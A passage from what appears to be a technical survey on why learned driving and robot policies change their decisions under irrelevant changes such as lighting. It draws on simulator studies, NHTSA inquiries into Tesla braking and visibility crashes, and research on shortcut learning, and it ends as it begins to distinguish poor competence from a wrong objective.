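| Alpamayo-R1 | 37.8 | 59.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 29.8 | 45.9% |

DiffusionDriveV2 scores higher than the original DiffusionDrive on NAVSIM's recorded scenes but much lower here. Zhao and colleagues also found that the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell sharply once the simulated drive lasted longer than the four-second plan. This finding is based on only about five policies, but it may help explain why some methods ranked in the opposite order on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive.

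These scores partly reflect the simulator's appearance, because most of the policies were trained on real camera images and the simulator renders its own. When the researchers kept the car's positions fixed and changed only how the scene looked, the plans became much worse. Adding a network that converted the image features back to the kind produced by the training images recovered much of the loss. The change in appearance was far larger than dimming the light, but the result shows that appearance alone can disrupt planning and that part of the damage is reversible.

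Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to training that rewards matching the whole recorded path, although the car follows only the start of each plan. When they used the simulator's scoring to choose among each policy's candidate plans, the policies drove better, and the advantage grew on longer drives. The policies had therefore often generated a better plan than the one they chose.

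Their remedy includes a rule that the car keeps the rest of its old plan unless a new one scores higher, which could suppress brief flips. Together with a better method of scoring plans and the corrected image features, this rule raised DiffusionDrive's score from 43.3 to 67.8. The scoring method assumes an accurate map and knowledge of other road users' positions and motion. If a car had to get this information from the same darkened camera images, the plan scores could be wrong as well.

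### Trials in which only the appearance changed

Closed-loop trials that change only the light are rare. Codevilla's team changed the town along with the weather, and Ul Haq's scenarios varied many features at once. The full-size car used to test random patch selection drove on a park road in daylight and in a dim garage, so its surroundings changed along with the light. By contrast, Baresi's team kept the simulated road fixed while changing the scenery and weather.

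The Donkey Car results for contrast, brightness and saturation are the clearest evidence on lighting, because the researchers changed only the images.

| Outcome of 45 laps | Simulated | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the track | 18 | 7 |
| Left the track and returned | 6 | 2 |
| Left the track and did not return | 21 | 36 |

The physical car left the track for good in 80% of these laps. Some of the stronger settings may have hidden the track markings, but that can't explain every failure. Each network drove three of these laps at the mildest strength. The physical DAVE-2 and Chauffeur networks each completed only one clean lap at any strength, so each must have left the track in at least two of its three mildest laps. Both had driven 50 clean laps on unaltered images, so chance is unlikely to explain these failures.

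Simulation underestimated the problem, since at least 11 of the 18 changes that the simulated car handled without leaving the track made the physical car leave it. However, the networks had learned from only 30 laps of one small track, so the 80% figure is a poor guide to how often a car with far more varied training would fail. None of these trials measured how often a change in light alone makes a full-size car leave its lane or collide.

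### Which single-image findings matter on the road

Lighting flips are more worrying than most brief errors because changes in lighting usually last. A cloud or a tunnel can darken hundreds of consecutive frames, and a policy that steers the wrong way at a particular brightness may keep doing so until the light changes. The guardrail picture can't show whether this would happen because it is a single frame. A tester could find out with little effort by darkening the next second of recorded video and checking whether the error stays in the same direction.

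Errors in random directions largely cancel. Twenty equal steering errors typically change the car's heading about 4.5 times as much as one error if their signs are random, but 20 times as much if they all have the same sign. Flips caused by fresh camera noise on each frame, or by flicker in generated snow, are therefore less likely to move the car far. DiffusionDrive, SimLingo and LTF planned higher speeds in darkened images, on average across many scenes, so those changes are more likely to add up.

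Ul Haq and colleagues removed the colour from Udacity's test images and found that the steering of each of their three models changed by no more than 0.006° on average. A few images could still have caused large changes, but ordinary colour differences are unlikely to make these models steer off course.

Judging most flips of a few degrees, or plan shifts of less than a metre, requires a closed-loop trial, because their effect depends on whether the policy corrects them. It may correct them less well in the same poor light. The trial should repeat one route with the same traffic at several brightness levels, with repeated runs in unchanged light as a baseline.

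A partial check would take fewer resources. The method in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* adds artificial views to recorded scenes to show what the car might see if it left the recorded path, and darkening those views would show whether a policy still steers back towards the lane in poor light.

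## Investigations of cars on public roads

On public roads the light changes constantly, but so do other conditions that a tester would hold constant. Most evidence from ordinary driving comes from complaints, crash reports and inquiries by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Two of its inquiries into Tesla cars are relevant to spurious flips. One concerns crashes in glare, fog and dust, which can hide the road from a camera. The other concerns cars that braked suddenly with nothing ahead of them, which is the closest counterpart to a spurious flip on public roads.

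Both involve driver-assistance features that a human must supervise. Tesla's Traffic-Aware Cruise Control controls speed, Autopilot also steers within a lane, and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, drives on city streets as well.

### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened the visibility inquiry in October 2024 after four reported crashes. It asked whether FSD could detect reduced visibility and respond properly, whether similar crashes had happened, and how Tesla had updated the software. In March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which could lead to a recall, according to the trade outlet TTNews. By then it had identified nine crashes, one fatal. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. NHTSA (2026) describes its focus as whether FSD can detect that its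 view has degraded and alert the driver in time.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports the findings so far. In the crashes the investigators reviewed, FSD either failed to detect the conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In the further crashes they found in Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

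Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone in mid-2021, and it added software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. It started work on an update to that software on 28 June 2024, the day after it told NHTSA about a fatal crash that had happened in November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

These crashes mostly involve changes, such as glare, that destroy relevant information. The alleged fault is that FSD carried on without warning the driver in time. This is nearly the opposite of a spurious flip, in which an irrelevant change alters the decision. A metamorphic test that required the same speed and steering with and without glare would pass this behaviour.

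NHTSA's definition of "reduced visibility" also suggests that its investigation is not about spurious flips. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter NHTSA sent to Tesla on 2 July, limits the term to conditions that the vehicle cannot clear and that keep it from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. It notes that headlights may clear ordinary darkness and wipers may clear rain. A slight darkening that left the whole road visible would probably fall outside the definition, even if the car swerved. Glare could still cause a flip, for instance if a network steered towards the bright patch, as the old DAVE robot seemed to do. But NHTSA describes missed vehicles and late alerts, not swerving.

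The letter also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A poor alert can contribute to a crash regardless of what the steering network does.

Tesla had until 12 August to answer but could request more time. After a crash on 13 October, Digital Trends still described the inquiry as under way. The March findings are concerns that justified further work and do not amount to a ruling that FSD is defective.

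### Braking on clear roads

NHTSA opened the braking inquiry on 16 February 2022 and announced its closure on 2 July 2026, in a document dated 29 June. Its figures for the start of the inquiry differ. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) lists 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists 314 complaints by the opening date and a total of 695,000 Model 3s and Model Ys from 2021 and 2022.

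Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. These reports correspond to decelerations between 1.5 m/s² (ordinary braking) and 8.9 m/s² (an emergency stop).

Many complaints mentioned sunny weather and shadows on the road. A shadow is usually an irrelevant change, since the lane and traffic remain visible and the driver has no reason to brake. If shadows triggered the braking, these were spurious flips in speed. NHTSA did not establish that they did, and it doesn't give the number of complaints that mentioned shadows or how often the same cars crossed shadows without braking. If drivers mostly use cruise control on highways in daytime, many complaints would mention sun and shadows even if neither caused the braking. The closing document doesn't mention overpasses.

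NHTSA also found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the move from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Radar might have shown that a dark patch was not an obstacle. The timing only weakly supports this explanation, because complaints began to climb in November 2021, several months after the change began, and Tesla's software and the number of cars on the road may have changed in the meantime.

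NHTSA closed the inquiry because it saw little danger. It had identified no collisions, and the cars had stayed in their lanes and had not come to a complete stop. In February and March 2022, Tesla had released two software updates aimed at the problem, and NHTSA counted only 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The agency added that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no safety defect exists. NHTSA based its decision on the risk of harm, so the closure does not settle whether the cars had braked for something irrelevant.

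The harm depends partly on how closely other drivers follow. If a car slows by 20 mph and the driver behind brakes equally hard 1.5 seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by about 13 metres. At 70 mph, a driver two seconds behind has a gap of 63 metres, but one 0.4 seconds behind has less than 13 and would hit the car in front. The complaints don't show how much the cars would have slowed without intervention, because drivers usually cut the braking short by pressing the accelerator.

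Newer cars may have the same problem. In a complaint republished in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11673710* (2025), the owner of a 2026 Model Y reported that it slowed from 75 to 50 mph in two seconds and said they could reproduce this on several roads. This is one unverified report, but the car is too new for the closed inquiry to have covered it.

The same setting can affect both how often a car brakes falsely and how often it misses other vehicles. Suppose the software brakes whenever its estimated probability of an obstacle exceeds a threshold, and it estimates 0.4 for a shadow and 0.3 for a real car in glare. It brakes for both if the threshold is 0.2 and for neither if it is 0.5. No threshold makes it brake for the car and ignore the shadow. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla what it has done since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and what trade-offs it observed.

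### Cars that stopped on freeways

In late August 2026, the news site Electrek linked reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA to two crashes in which the Tesla drivers died. In Florida, a truck hit a 2020 Model 3 that was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 at about 9:25 p.m. on 6 October 2025. In Arizona, a pickup struck another 2020 Model 3 from behind while it was stopped on a freeway in Mesa just after 3 a.m. on 31 October (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*).

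Tesla's report on the Florida crash lists the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as 0 mph. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* convincingly matches this report to the crash, since the place, month and model agree and the time is within minutes of the one the police gave. But the police said they didn't know why the car had stopped, and Tesla withheld its account of the crash and the software version as confidential.

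False braking is therefore an allegation. Electrek says it does not know whether the system caused the death, and mentions a medical emergency as a possibility. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* adds that the drivers may have fallen asleep and the system may have stopped the cars for that reason. In that case, the software would have been following a safety rule, even if it stopped the cars in a dangerous place.

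The closed braking inquiry gives some reason to doubt that false braking alone explains the stops. Its complaints describe cars slowing briefly without coming to a halt, often in sunshine, whereas both of these crashes happened at night. However, false braking and a medical emergency could have combined, because an incapacitated driver can't end unwanted braking by pressing the accelerator as an alert driver can.

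Other recent cases have similar gaps. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash that outwardly resembles a steering flip, but Tesla redacted the details here too. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports further deaths with one of the systems listed as engaged. In some cases it is uncertain whether the system was even on. After a Tesla hit a patrol car in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026, the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, but they had not confirmed this. Land Line's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ crashes pile up in California* describes a pedestrian's death nine days later, where the claim that FSD was on also came from the driver.

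### Limits of crash reports and complaints

A flip that the driver corrects leaves no crash report. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a manufacturer must report a crash involving driver assistance only if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash resulted in a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with someone such as a pedestrian. The system may not have caused a reported crash, and may have stopped steering before impact.

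The reports can't be used to calculate crash rates either, because companies don't have to tell NHTSA how far their cars have driven. Companies whose cars send back more data also learn of more crashes. A company must file a report before it has verified the information.

Complaints are no better as a measure of frequency. The braking inquiry counted about 25,900 incidents after removing duplicates, or 37 for every 1,000 cars. One owner may have reported several events while many others reported none, and nobody knows how many miles the cars were driven. Publicity also affects the number of complaints. Complaints to NHTSA rose from 99 to 314 in the seven weeks before the inquiry opened, and NHTSA observed that they tended to coincide with a recall, the opening of the inquiry and media coverage. The later decline may partly reflect fading attention.

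Even investigators with access to company data struggle to assign causes. NHTSA examined 956 crashes in an earlier inquiry into Autopilot, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). It set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, the other driver was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was unrelated. The other 467 included 211 frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, but this finding about supervision doesn't explain why the software failed to brake. A separate NHTSA inquiry concerns traffic violations by FSD, mostly at intersections. A violation is a spurious flip only if something irrelevant triggered it.

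A road incident also lacks the comparison that defines a flip. When a car brakes at a shadow, nobody can replay that moment on the road with only the shadow removed, because a later drive involves different traffic and light, and perhaps different software. The fault may also lie outside the driving policy, and the driver can't feel the difference. A perception module may report an obstacle that isn't there, causing a sound policy to brake, or a hand-written rule may trigger the stop.

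### Records that could settle a case

For each crash in the visibility inquiry, NHTSA has asked Tesla for the software version, the number and timing of alerts, the car's internal logs, and video with and without the software's annotations. It has also asked for a rendering that shows the planned path and nearby road users. Similar records would help explain an unexpected stop.

| Possible cause | Evidence to look for |
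|---|---|
| The driver braked | A brake-pedal signal in the logs |
| The driver did not respond | Repeated alerts before the car slowed |
| Something real was in the way | An obstacle in the plain video |
| The software detected a false obstacle | An object in the annotated video where the plain video shows empty road |
| The planner slowed without an obstacle | A planned path that slows although the software had detected nothing |

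If one network turns images directly into a path, the annotations may not show what the network responded to, and the last two causes are hard to separate.

Outsiders seldom see such records. According to Popa, the Dutch regulator approved FSD in April 2026 but sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. HotNews.ro's *Mașini Tesla puse pe autopilot s-au oprit în mijlocul autostrăzii în SUA* reports that the judge in an Australian lawsuit over unexpected braking suggested that an independent examiner inspect Tesla's internal engineering systems.

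A false obstacle detected exactly where a shadow falls would suggest that the shadow caused the braking, but would not prove it. To confirm the cause, an engineer would need to run the same software version on the recorded sensor data, check that it brakes again, then edit out the shadow and repeat the run. If the software no longer brakes without the shadow, but still brakes after equally large edits elsewhere in the scene, the shadow caused the braking.

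When a car brakes repeatedly at the same place, as the Model Y owner claimed, a tester could also learn a good deal without Tesla's records by repeating the drive in different weather. For example, the car might brake on eight of ten sunny drives and none of ten overcast ones, with the same software throughout. If the weather made no difference, the chance of all eight falling on sunny drives would be about 1 in 2,800. More sunny drives, at an hour when the shadows miss the road, would help separate the effect of the shadows from that of bright light.

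## Why policies learn to use irrelevant features

A common explanation for why a policy uses an irrelevant feature is that the feature accompanied certain actions in the training data, so the policy could use it to predict them. Researchers call this shortcut learning and have deliberately produced it in video games and robot arms. But flips can have other causes. Repeated drives could show that shadows make a car brake, but neither they nor a single pair of images can show which cause is responsible.

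### Left bends in bright light

Suppose a training set contains 100 frames, half from left bends and half from right bends, and the driver steered 10° into every bend. 48 of the 50 left bends are bright because they were filmed at noon, and 48 of the 50 right bends are dim because they were filmed at dusk. One policy steers left in bright images and right in dim ones, so it steers the wrong way in 4 frames. Another follows the road edges but misreads 4 frames in which parked cars hide the edges.

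| Frames | Brightness policy wrong | Road-edge policy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 4% | 4% |
| Same bends, all dim | 50% | 4% |
| Same bends, bright and dim swapped | 96% | 4% |

Testing on further frames from the same drives would not reveal the difference, because the left bends would mostly be bright there too.

Training can also combine the two cues. Suppose each one predicts the driver's angle with an independent random error of 5°. The best linear formula that uses only the road edges has a typical error of 4.5°. The best one that uses both cues gives each a weight of 0.44 and has a typical error of 3.3°, so training to reduce the squared error leads to the second formula. On a left bend in bright light, both cues indicate 10° left and the policy steers 8.9° left. In dim light, the lighting cue indicates 10° right, so the two cancel out and the policy drives straight on. This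 is a spurious flip of 8.9°, even though the policy uses the road edges in both cases.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, define the problem formally. Let u be the factors that matter to the action and v those that don't. A policy has learned a shortcut if its action depends on v as well as u. This can happen when the two are linked in training, that is, when

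p(u, v) ≠ p(u) · p(v).

In the example, 48% of frames show a left bend in bright light, compared with the 25% (0.5 × 0.5) expected if bend direction and brightness were independent. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) adds that a network may learn the irrelevant feature v, even when the relevant feature u predicts the action better, if v is easier to learn. Measuring brightness only requires averaging pixels, while finding a road edge takes more computation.

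### Copying the previous action

In imitation learning, a policy can easily come to rely on the expert's last action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a camera that films the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy trained on these images might learn to brake only when the light is on. This is causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it.

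The brake light example is a thought experiment, but a simple calculation shows why a policy might learn to rely on the light. Suppose a driver brakes for two seconds in every twenty, filmed at 30 frames a second. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on repeats the driver's previous action, so it is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends, or 2 frames in 600. On the road, the same policy would never start to brake, because the light comes on only after the brakes are applied.

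In their experiments, the researchers added the expert's previous action to the input in two control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, it appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. Policies trained without it approached the expert's score as demonstrations increased, while those trained with it needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the policy given the number predicted held-out expert actions better but scored lower when it played.

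The team then trained a policy with random parts of its input switched off and played the game with different combinations to see which scored best. In Pong and UpNDown, this restored the score to that of a comparable policy that never saw the number. In Pong, the method also correctly identified the number as irrelevant. When the researchers varied the features it had classed as irrelevant, the number changed but the ball and paddles did not move.

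Evidence from driving supports the same conclusion but is less specific. De Haan and colleagues report results that Dequan Wang's team obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Policies that received the car's recent path predicted recorded driving better than policies that didn't, but they drove about half as far and averaged 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3. The path contains more information than the previous action, so the comparison doesn't prove that copying the previous action caused the worse driving.

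*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) describes a related fault, called the inertia problem, in policies driving in the CARLA simulator. The policies received the car's speed as well as an image. In the recordings, a stopped car usually stays stopped in the next frame, so a speed of zero predicts no throttle. Some policies stopped and then never set off again. More recordings don't help if they repeat the same correlation. The inertia problem became more common as the training data grew from 2 to 100 hours, and in most conditions 10 hours of data gave the best results.

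The team reduced the problem by also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, so that the policy would depend less on the speed reading. In an unfamiliar town and weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still got stuck. The policy fails to act on a relevant change, such as a light turning green, because the car's speed predicts the usual action so well. This isn't a spurious flip, since speed is relevant to driving.

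### Timers and target points

Shortcuts also arise when a policy learns from rewards instead of an expert. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained policies on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, with a reward for moving the character to the right. A timer on the scoreboard runs as the character advances, so it roughly indicates how far the character has got. The researchers call it observational overfitting when a policy relies on visible features that accompany progress in training but do not affect how the game works.

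A policy that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points, so the timer was enough to learn the training levels. This does not show that a policy with a full view relied on the timer. Covering the scoreboard during training gave better evidence of such reliance. The average reward on 11 new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The gain is modest, so the timer was probably only one of several such cues.

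Driving policies can learn to rely on target points, which many of them receive in CARLA. These points mark the route about every 30 metres and always lie in the centre of the lane. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) replaced the points with commands such as "turn right" in the TransFuser policy, and the share of the route it completed fell from 84% to 56%.

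To find out why, the researchers forced cars out of their lanes. The policies planned a path straight towards the nearest target point, which brought the car back to the lane centre if the point was close. If the point lay beyond a bend, the path cut the corner into the opposing lane. In one such case, TransFuser's separate output marking the road was quite accurate, so the network had the information to follow the bend but didn't use it to plan the path.

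The researchers suspected the cause was a step that averages image features over the whole scene, which discards their positions. Replacing it with one that keeps positions raised route completion to 93% and cut collisions with static objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. The network's design can therefore affect how strongly a policy relies on a shortcut, even with the same training data. Training on shifted and rotated views reduced collisions with static objects to 0.10 per kilometre.

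### Current robot and driving policies

Large modern policies learn shortcuts too. Xing and colleagues instructed three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings, to put a spoon on a towel in simulation. All three consistently tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task from a different part of the training data.

They also created a shortcut in π₀, a VLA already trained on large robot datasets. They retrained it on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B, then tested it with the pairings swapped. People assigned a shortcut score based on how far the arm did the task previously paired with the viewpoint instead of the task it was given.

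| Retraining data | Shortcut score | Success with swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Two linked tasks | 0.60 | 20% |
| Third object added, filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| Artificial views from the other camera added | 0.15 | 55% |

In the middle row, the first two instructions were still each tied to one viewpoint. But the viewpoint alone no longer identified the task, so the policy had to use the instruction to tell the third object from the others. It apparently then used the instruction for the original tasks as well.

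Varied training data doesn't help if the variation is correlated with the task. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoints, a smaller vision-language-action model's success on new pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero. A driving team would make the same mistake if it filmed each bend at only one hour of the day and used a different hour for each bend.

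The paper's theory explains this only in part. For two sub-datasets with no viewpoints or tasks in common, it measures the link between them by

normalised mutual information = 4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety (entropy, in bits) of the viewpoints and tasks within each sub-dataset. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C is 0 and the result is 1, a perfect link. With four equally common viewpoints in each, C is 4 and the result is 0.5. But each viewpoint still reveals the task with certainty. The measure fell only because there were more viewpoints to describe. In the experiments, greater variety did reduce shortcuts, perhaps because a cue with many forms is harder to learn.

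*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real-robot version of the bright-bend example. A robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In training, each movement was more common with one background colour. The researchers traced the robot's failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulling against a white background. After they rebalanced the data, the robot succeeded in 84% of trials. They kept the background white in testing, so the experiment doesn't show whether changing the colour alone would have changed the movement.

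*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) changes the training method instead of only adding varied data and reports smaller performance losses than comparable methods when the camera, lighting or background changes. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) hides the less important parts of the image and notes that robotics researchers have only recently begun to study shortcuts.

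The evidence from driving is less direct. Mallak and colleagues confirmed that BLIP-2's patch features overlap heavily, with 17 of 64 components accounting for 90% of the variation, but they didn't identify any particular accidental pattern their policies used.

### What a saliency map shows

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that seem to matter most to a network's output. In 2017, Bojarski and colleagues made one for PilotNet using its five convolutional layers, which detect visual features. Their method averages the activity at each position within a layer, enlarges the top layer's map to fit the layer below, and multiplies it by that layer's map. It repeats this down to the image, so values stay high only where every layer was active.

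The maps look sensible. They highlighted parked cars on a road without painted lanes and the grass at the edge of another road. They also highlighted a construction vehicle of a kind the researchers believed was absent from the training data, and did not highlight a line from a crosswalk.

The team checked the maps by shifting the marked regions, widened by 30 pixels, and the background separately. Shifting the regions changed the steering much more than shifting the background did. This result is stronger evidence than the maps themselves because the test changes the input and measures the effect.

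The map alone can't show how a region affects the steering, because it leaves out the three later layers that turn the visual features into a steering command. Two networks with the same convolutional layers would produce the same map even if one steered left and the other right.

The map may also miss a weak influence spread over a large area. Ignoring the enlargement between layers, a region with an activity of 0.8 in all five layers gets a value of 0.33, while a region with 0.2 gets 0.0003. The second region would look irrelevant, although it could have a considerable effect if it covered half the image. Overall brightness is this kind of cue, since it depends a little on every pixel.

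A saliency map is most useful for choosing what to test next. In the Sonic study, the maps highlighted the timer, and covering the scoreboard confirmed that it mattered. The maps also highlighted clouds, which move backwards as the character runs forwards and so indicate progress. Song and colleagues suggest that the clouds were important for training, but they report no test with only the clouds removed.

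### The colour of the sky

A policy could learn to steer by the sky if, for instance, most left bends in its training data appeared under a clear sky. This remains a conjecture, because none of the driving experiments described above changed only the sky and measured the steering.

The PilotNet test comes close but can't settle whether the network used the sky's colour. It shifted all the background together, and a plain blue sky looks the same after it moves sideways, so a network that steered by the sky's colour would have passed. Baresi and colleagues repainted everything outside the road, which would include buildings and trees as well as any visible sky. The old DAVE robot seemed to steer towards a low sun, which is suggestive, but a low sun also causes glare and changes the light on the ground.

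To test directly whether a policy responds to sky colour, a tester could change the sky in recorded frames from blue to grey, keeping its average brightness and every other pixel the same. An equally large colour change to buildings would show whether the policy responds to the sky in particular or to any large edit. The tester should edit the image that the network receives, because PilotNet's input was only a section of the camera's view, and a policy can't respond to sky that has been cropped out.

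### Many equally good solutions

A policy may depend on brightness even if this gives it no advantage in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could produce many predictors that do about equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. Which one it produces may depend on arbitrary choices, such as the random starting weights.

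Suppose that every left bend in the training set is bright, every right bend is dim and the road edges are always visible. Then the formula

steering = α · (angle from edges) + (1 − α) · (angle from brightness)

fits the data perfectly for any value of α. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step and stops when they add up to 1. If the edge weight starts at 0.3 and the brightness weight at −0.3, they end at 0.8 and 0.2. If the starting weights are the other way round, so are the final ones. Both policies have zero training error. On a left bend in dim light, the first steers 6° left and the second 6° right.

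Song and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple control problem. When a policy's input includes both the useful state and a background tied to it, gradient descent can't remove the weight on the background. In their experiments, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of background values, and a camera image has many of these.

Real driving policies also vary with the random seed. Codevilla and colleagues trained two identical networks on the same data with different seeds. One often hit other vehicles, while the second crashed less but tended to stop for no reason. Starting from weights trained on general photographs made success rates much more consistent across seeds on empty streets, but barely more consistent in dense traffic. They did not test changes in light separately, so it isn't known how often such changes would flip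 the decisions of two such networks on different frames.

### Fragile features that really predict

A feature can be useful for prediction even if a tiny change to the image reverses it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many adversarial attacks work by altering such features. Let y be the correct label, either −1 or +1, and f(x) the value of a feature in image x, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is useful if

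E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image.

For example, suppose a faint texture has a value of +1 on 90% of right bends and −1 on 90% of left bends. Right bends are labelled +1 and left bends −1. The average of y · f(x) is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, so the texture is useful. If an attacker can shift its value by 2 without a person noticing, the average falls to −1.2, and the texture then usually indicates the wrong direction.

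To test whether such features exist in real images, the researchers changed photographs slightly so that a network misclassified each one, then labelled each with the class the network had wrongly assigned. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
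|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, wrong labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. If the rule labelled every dog a "cat", a network that learned from the dogs' visible shape would call real dogs cats and score very badly. The networks scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing among the ten classes would score 10%, so they must have learned something from the tiny changes that also helps to recognise ordinary photographs.

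Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't explain all adversarial examples. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't depend on useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of a particular set of weights. The altered features are also sometimes meaningful to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed the machine's label for most adversarial images more often than chance would predict.

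For driving, the argument means that a flip can come from a feature that really does help to predict steering. A faint pattern in the asphalt might do so on every road of a certain type, and training a network only to predict wouldn't discourage it from using the pattern. But the experiments used photographs of objects, and nobody in this line of work has shown that a steering network's flips come from such patterns. Brightness in the bend example is fragile for a different reason. Its link with left bends fails when someone drives the road at another hour, even without an attacker.

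### Telling the explanations apart

A decision flip under darker light has at least four possible explanations. The policy may use a cue that was linked to the action in training, or training may have picked one of many equally good solutions. The darker image may lie outside the range of the training data, where training has not constrained the output. Or the policy may already have been close to a different decision, so almost any small change would flip it.

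The last explanation applies best to policies that choose between options. Jaeger and colleagues built a policy that picks one of four target speeds. Suppose it gives 29 km/h a probability of 0.51 and a full stop 0.49. If a slight darkening of the image swaps those probabilities, a policy that takes the most likely option goes from 29 km/h to a stop, while one that averages the options by probability only slows from 14.8 to 14.2 km/h. In their tests, averaging reduced collisions with vehicles from 1.25 to 0.83 per kilometre. A policy that outputs a steering angle directly may not have this kind of jump, but sorting its angles into "left" and "right" introduces it.

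| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Cue linked to the action in training | Policies trained from different seeds flip the same way, and reversing the link in the training data reverses the flip |
| Many equally good solutions | Policies with the same training data and similar test error flip on different frames or in different directions |
| Light outside the training range | Flips begin near the edge of the brightness range in the training data |
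| Nearby decision boundary | The options were almost tied on the original image, and weak noise or slight brightening also causes flips |

A retraining experiment would show whether a policy's decisions flip because the light is unfamiliar or because the policy uses relative brightness as a cue. The tester adds darker frames to the training data but keeps left bends brighter than right ones. If unfamiliar light caused the flips, they should disappear. If the policy was using relative brightness, they should remain until the tester films both kinds of bend in the same light. Nvidia's retraining with different lighting fixed its car's trouble in sunshine, but it may have both widened the range of lighting and broken a link of this kind, so either change could explain the improvement.

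The explanations can also combine. When Jaeger and colleagues forced cars out of their lanes, the policies faced an unfamiliar scene and relied on a cue they had learned in normal driving. Policies trained with different seeds may also weight the same linked cue differently, as in the example with α.

The guardrail example is a single pair of images, which isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, although the slight darkening makes unfamiliar light a less likely cause. An easy first check would be whether average brightness helps predict the driver's steering angle in the Udacity recordings. If it doesn't, a simple link between light and steering is an unlikely cause. If it does, the next step would be to retrain the network on images in which left and right bends are equally bright.

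## Whether a flip reveals a different objective

We can know why a policy flips without knowing whether it has the wrong objective. A network that steers the wrong way on a darker image may have the right objective but drive poorly, or it may be competently pursuing a different one. The difference matters to people who study AI risk because a capable system with the wrong objective could do more harm than one that merely breaks down.

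### Intent, loss, function and goal

The designer's intent is the behaviour the designer wants, such as following the road safely. The loss is the number that training reduces, such as the squared difference from the driver's steering angle. The function is the mapping from images to commands that the trained network computes. A goal is an outcome that helps to predict the policy's behaviour when one assumes that the policy acts to bring it about.

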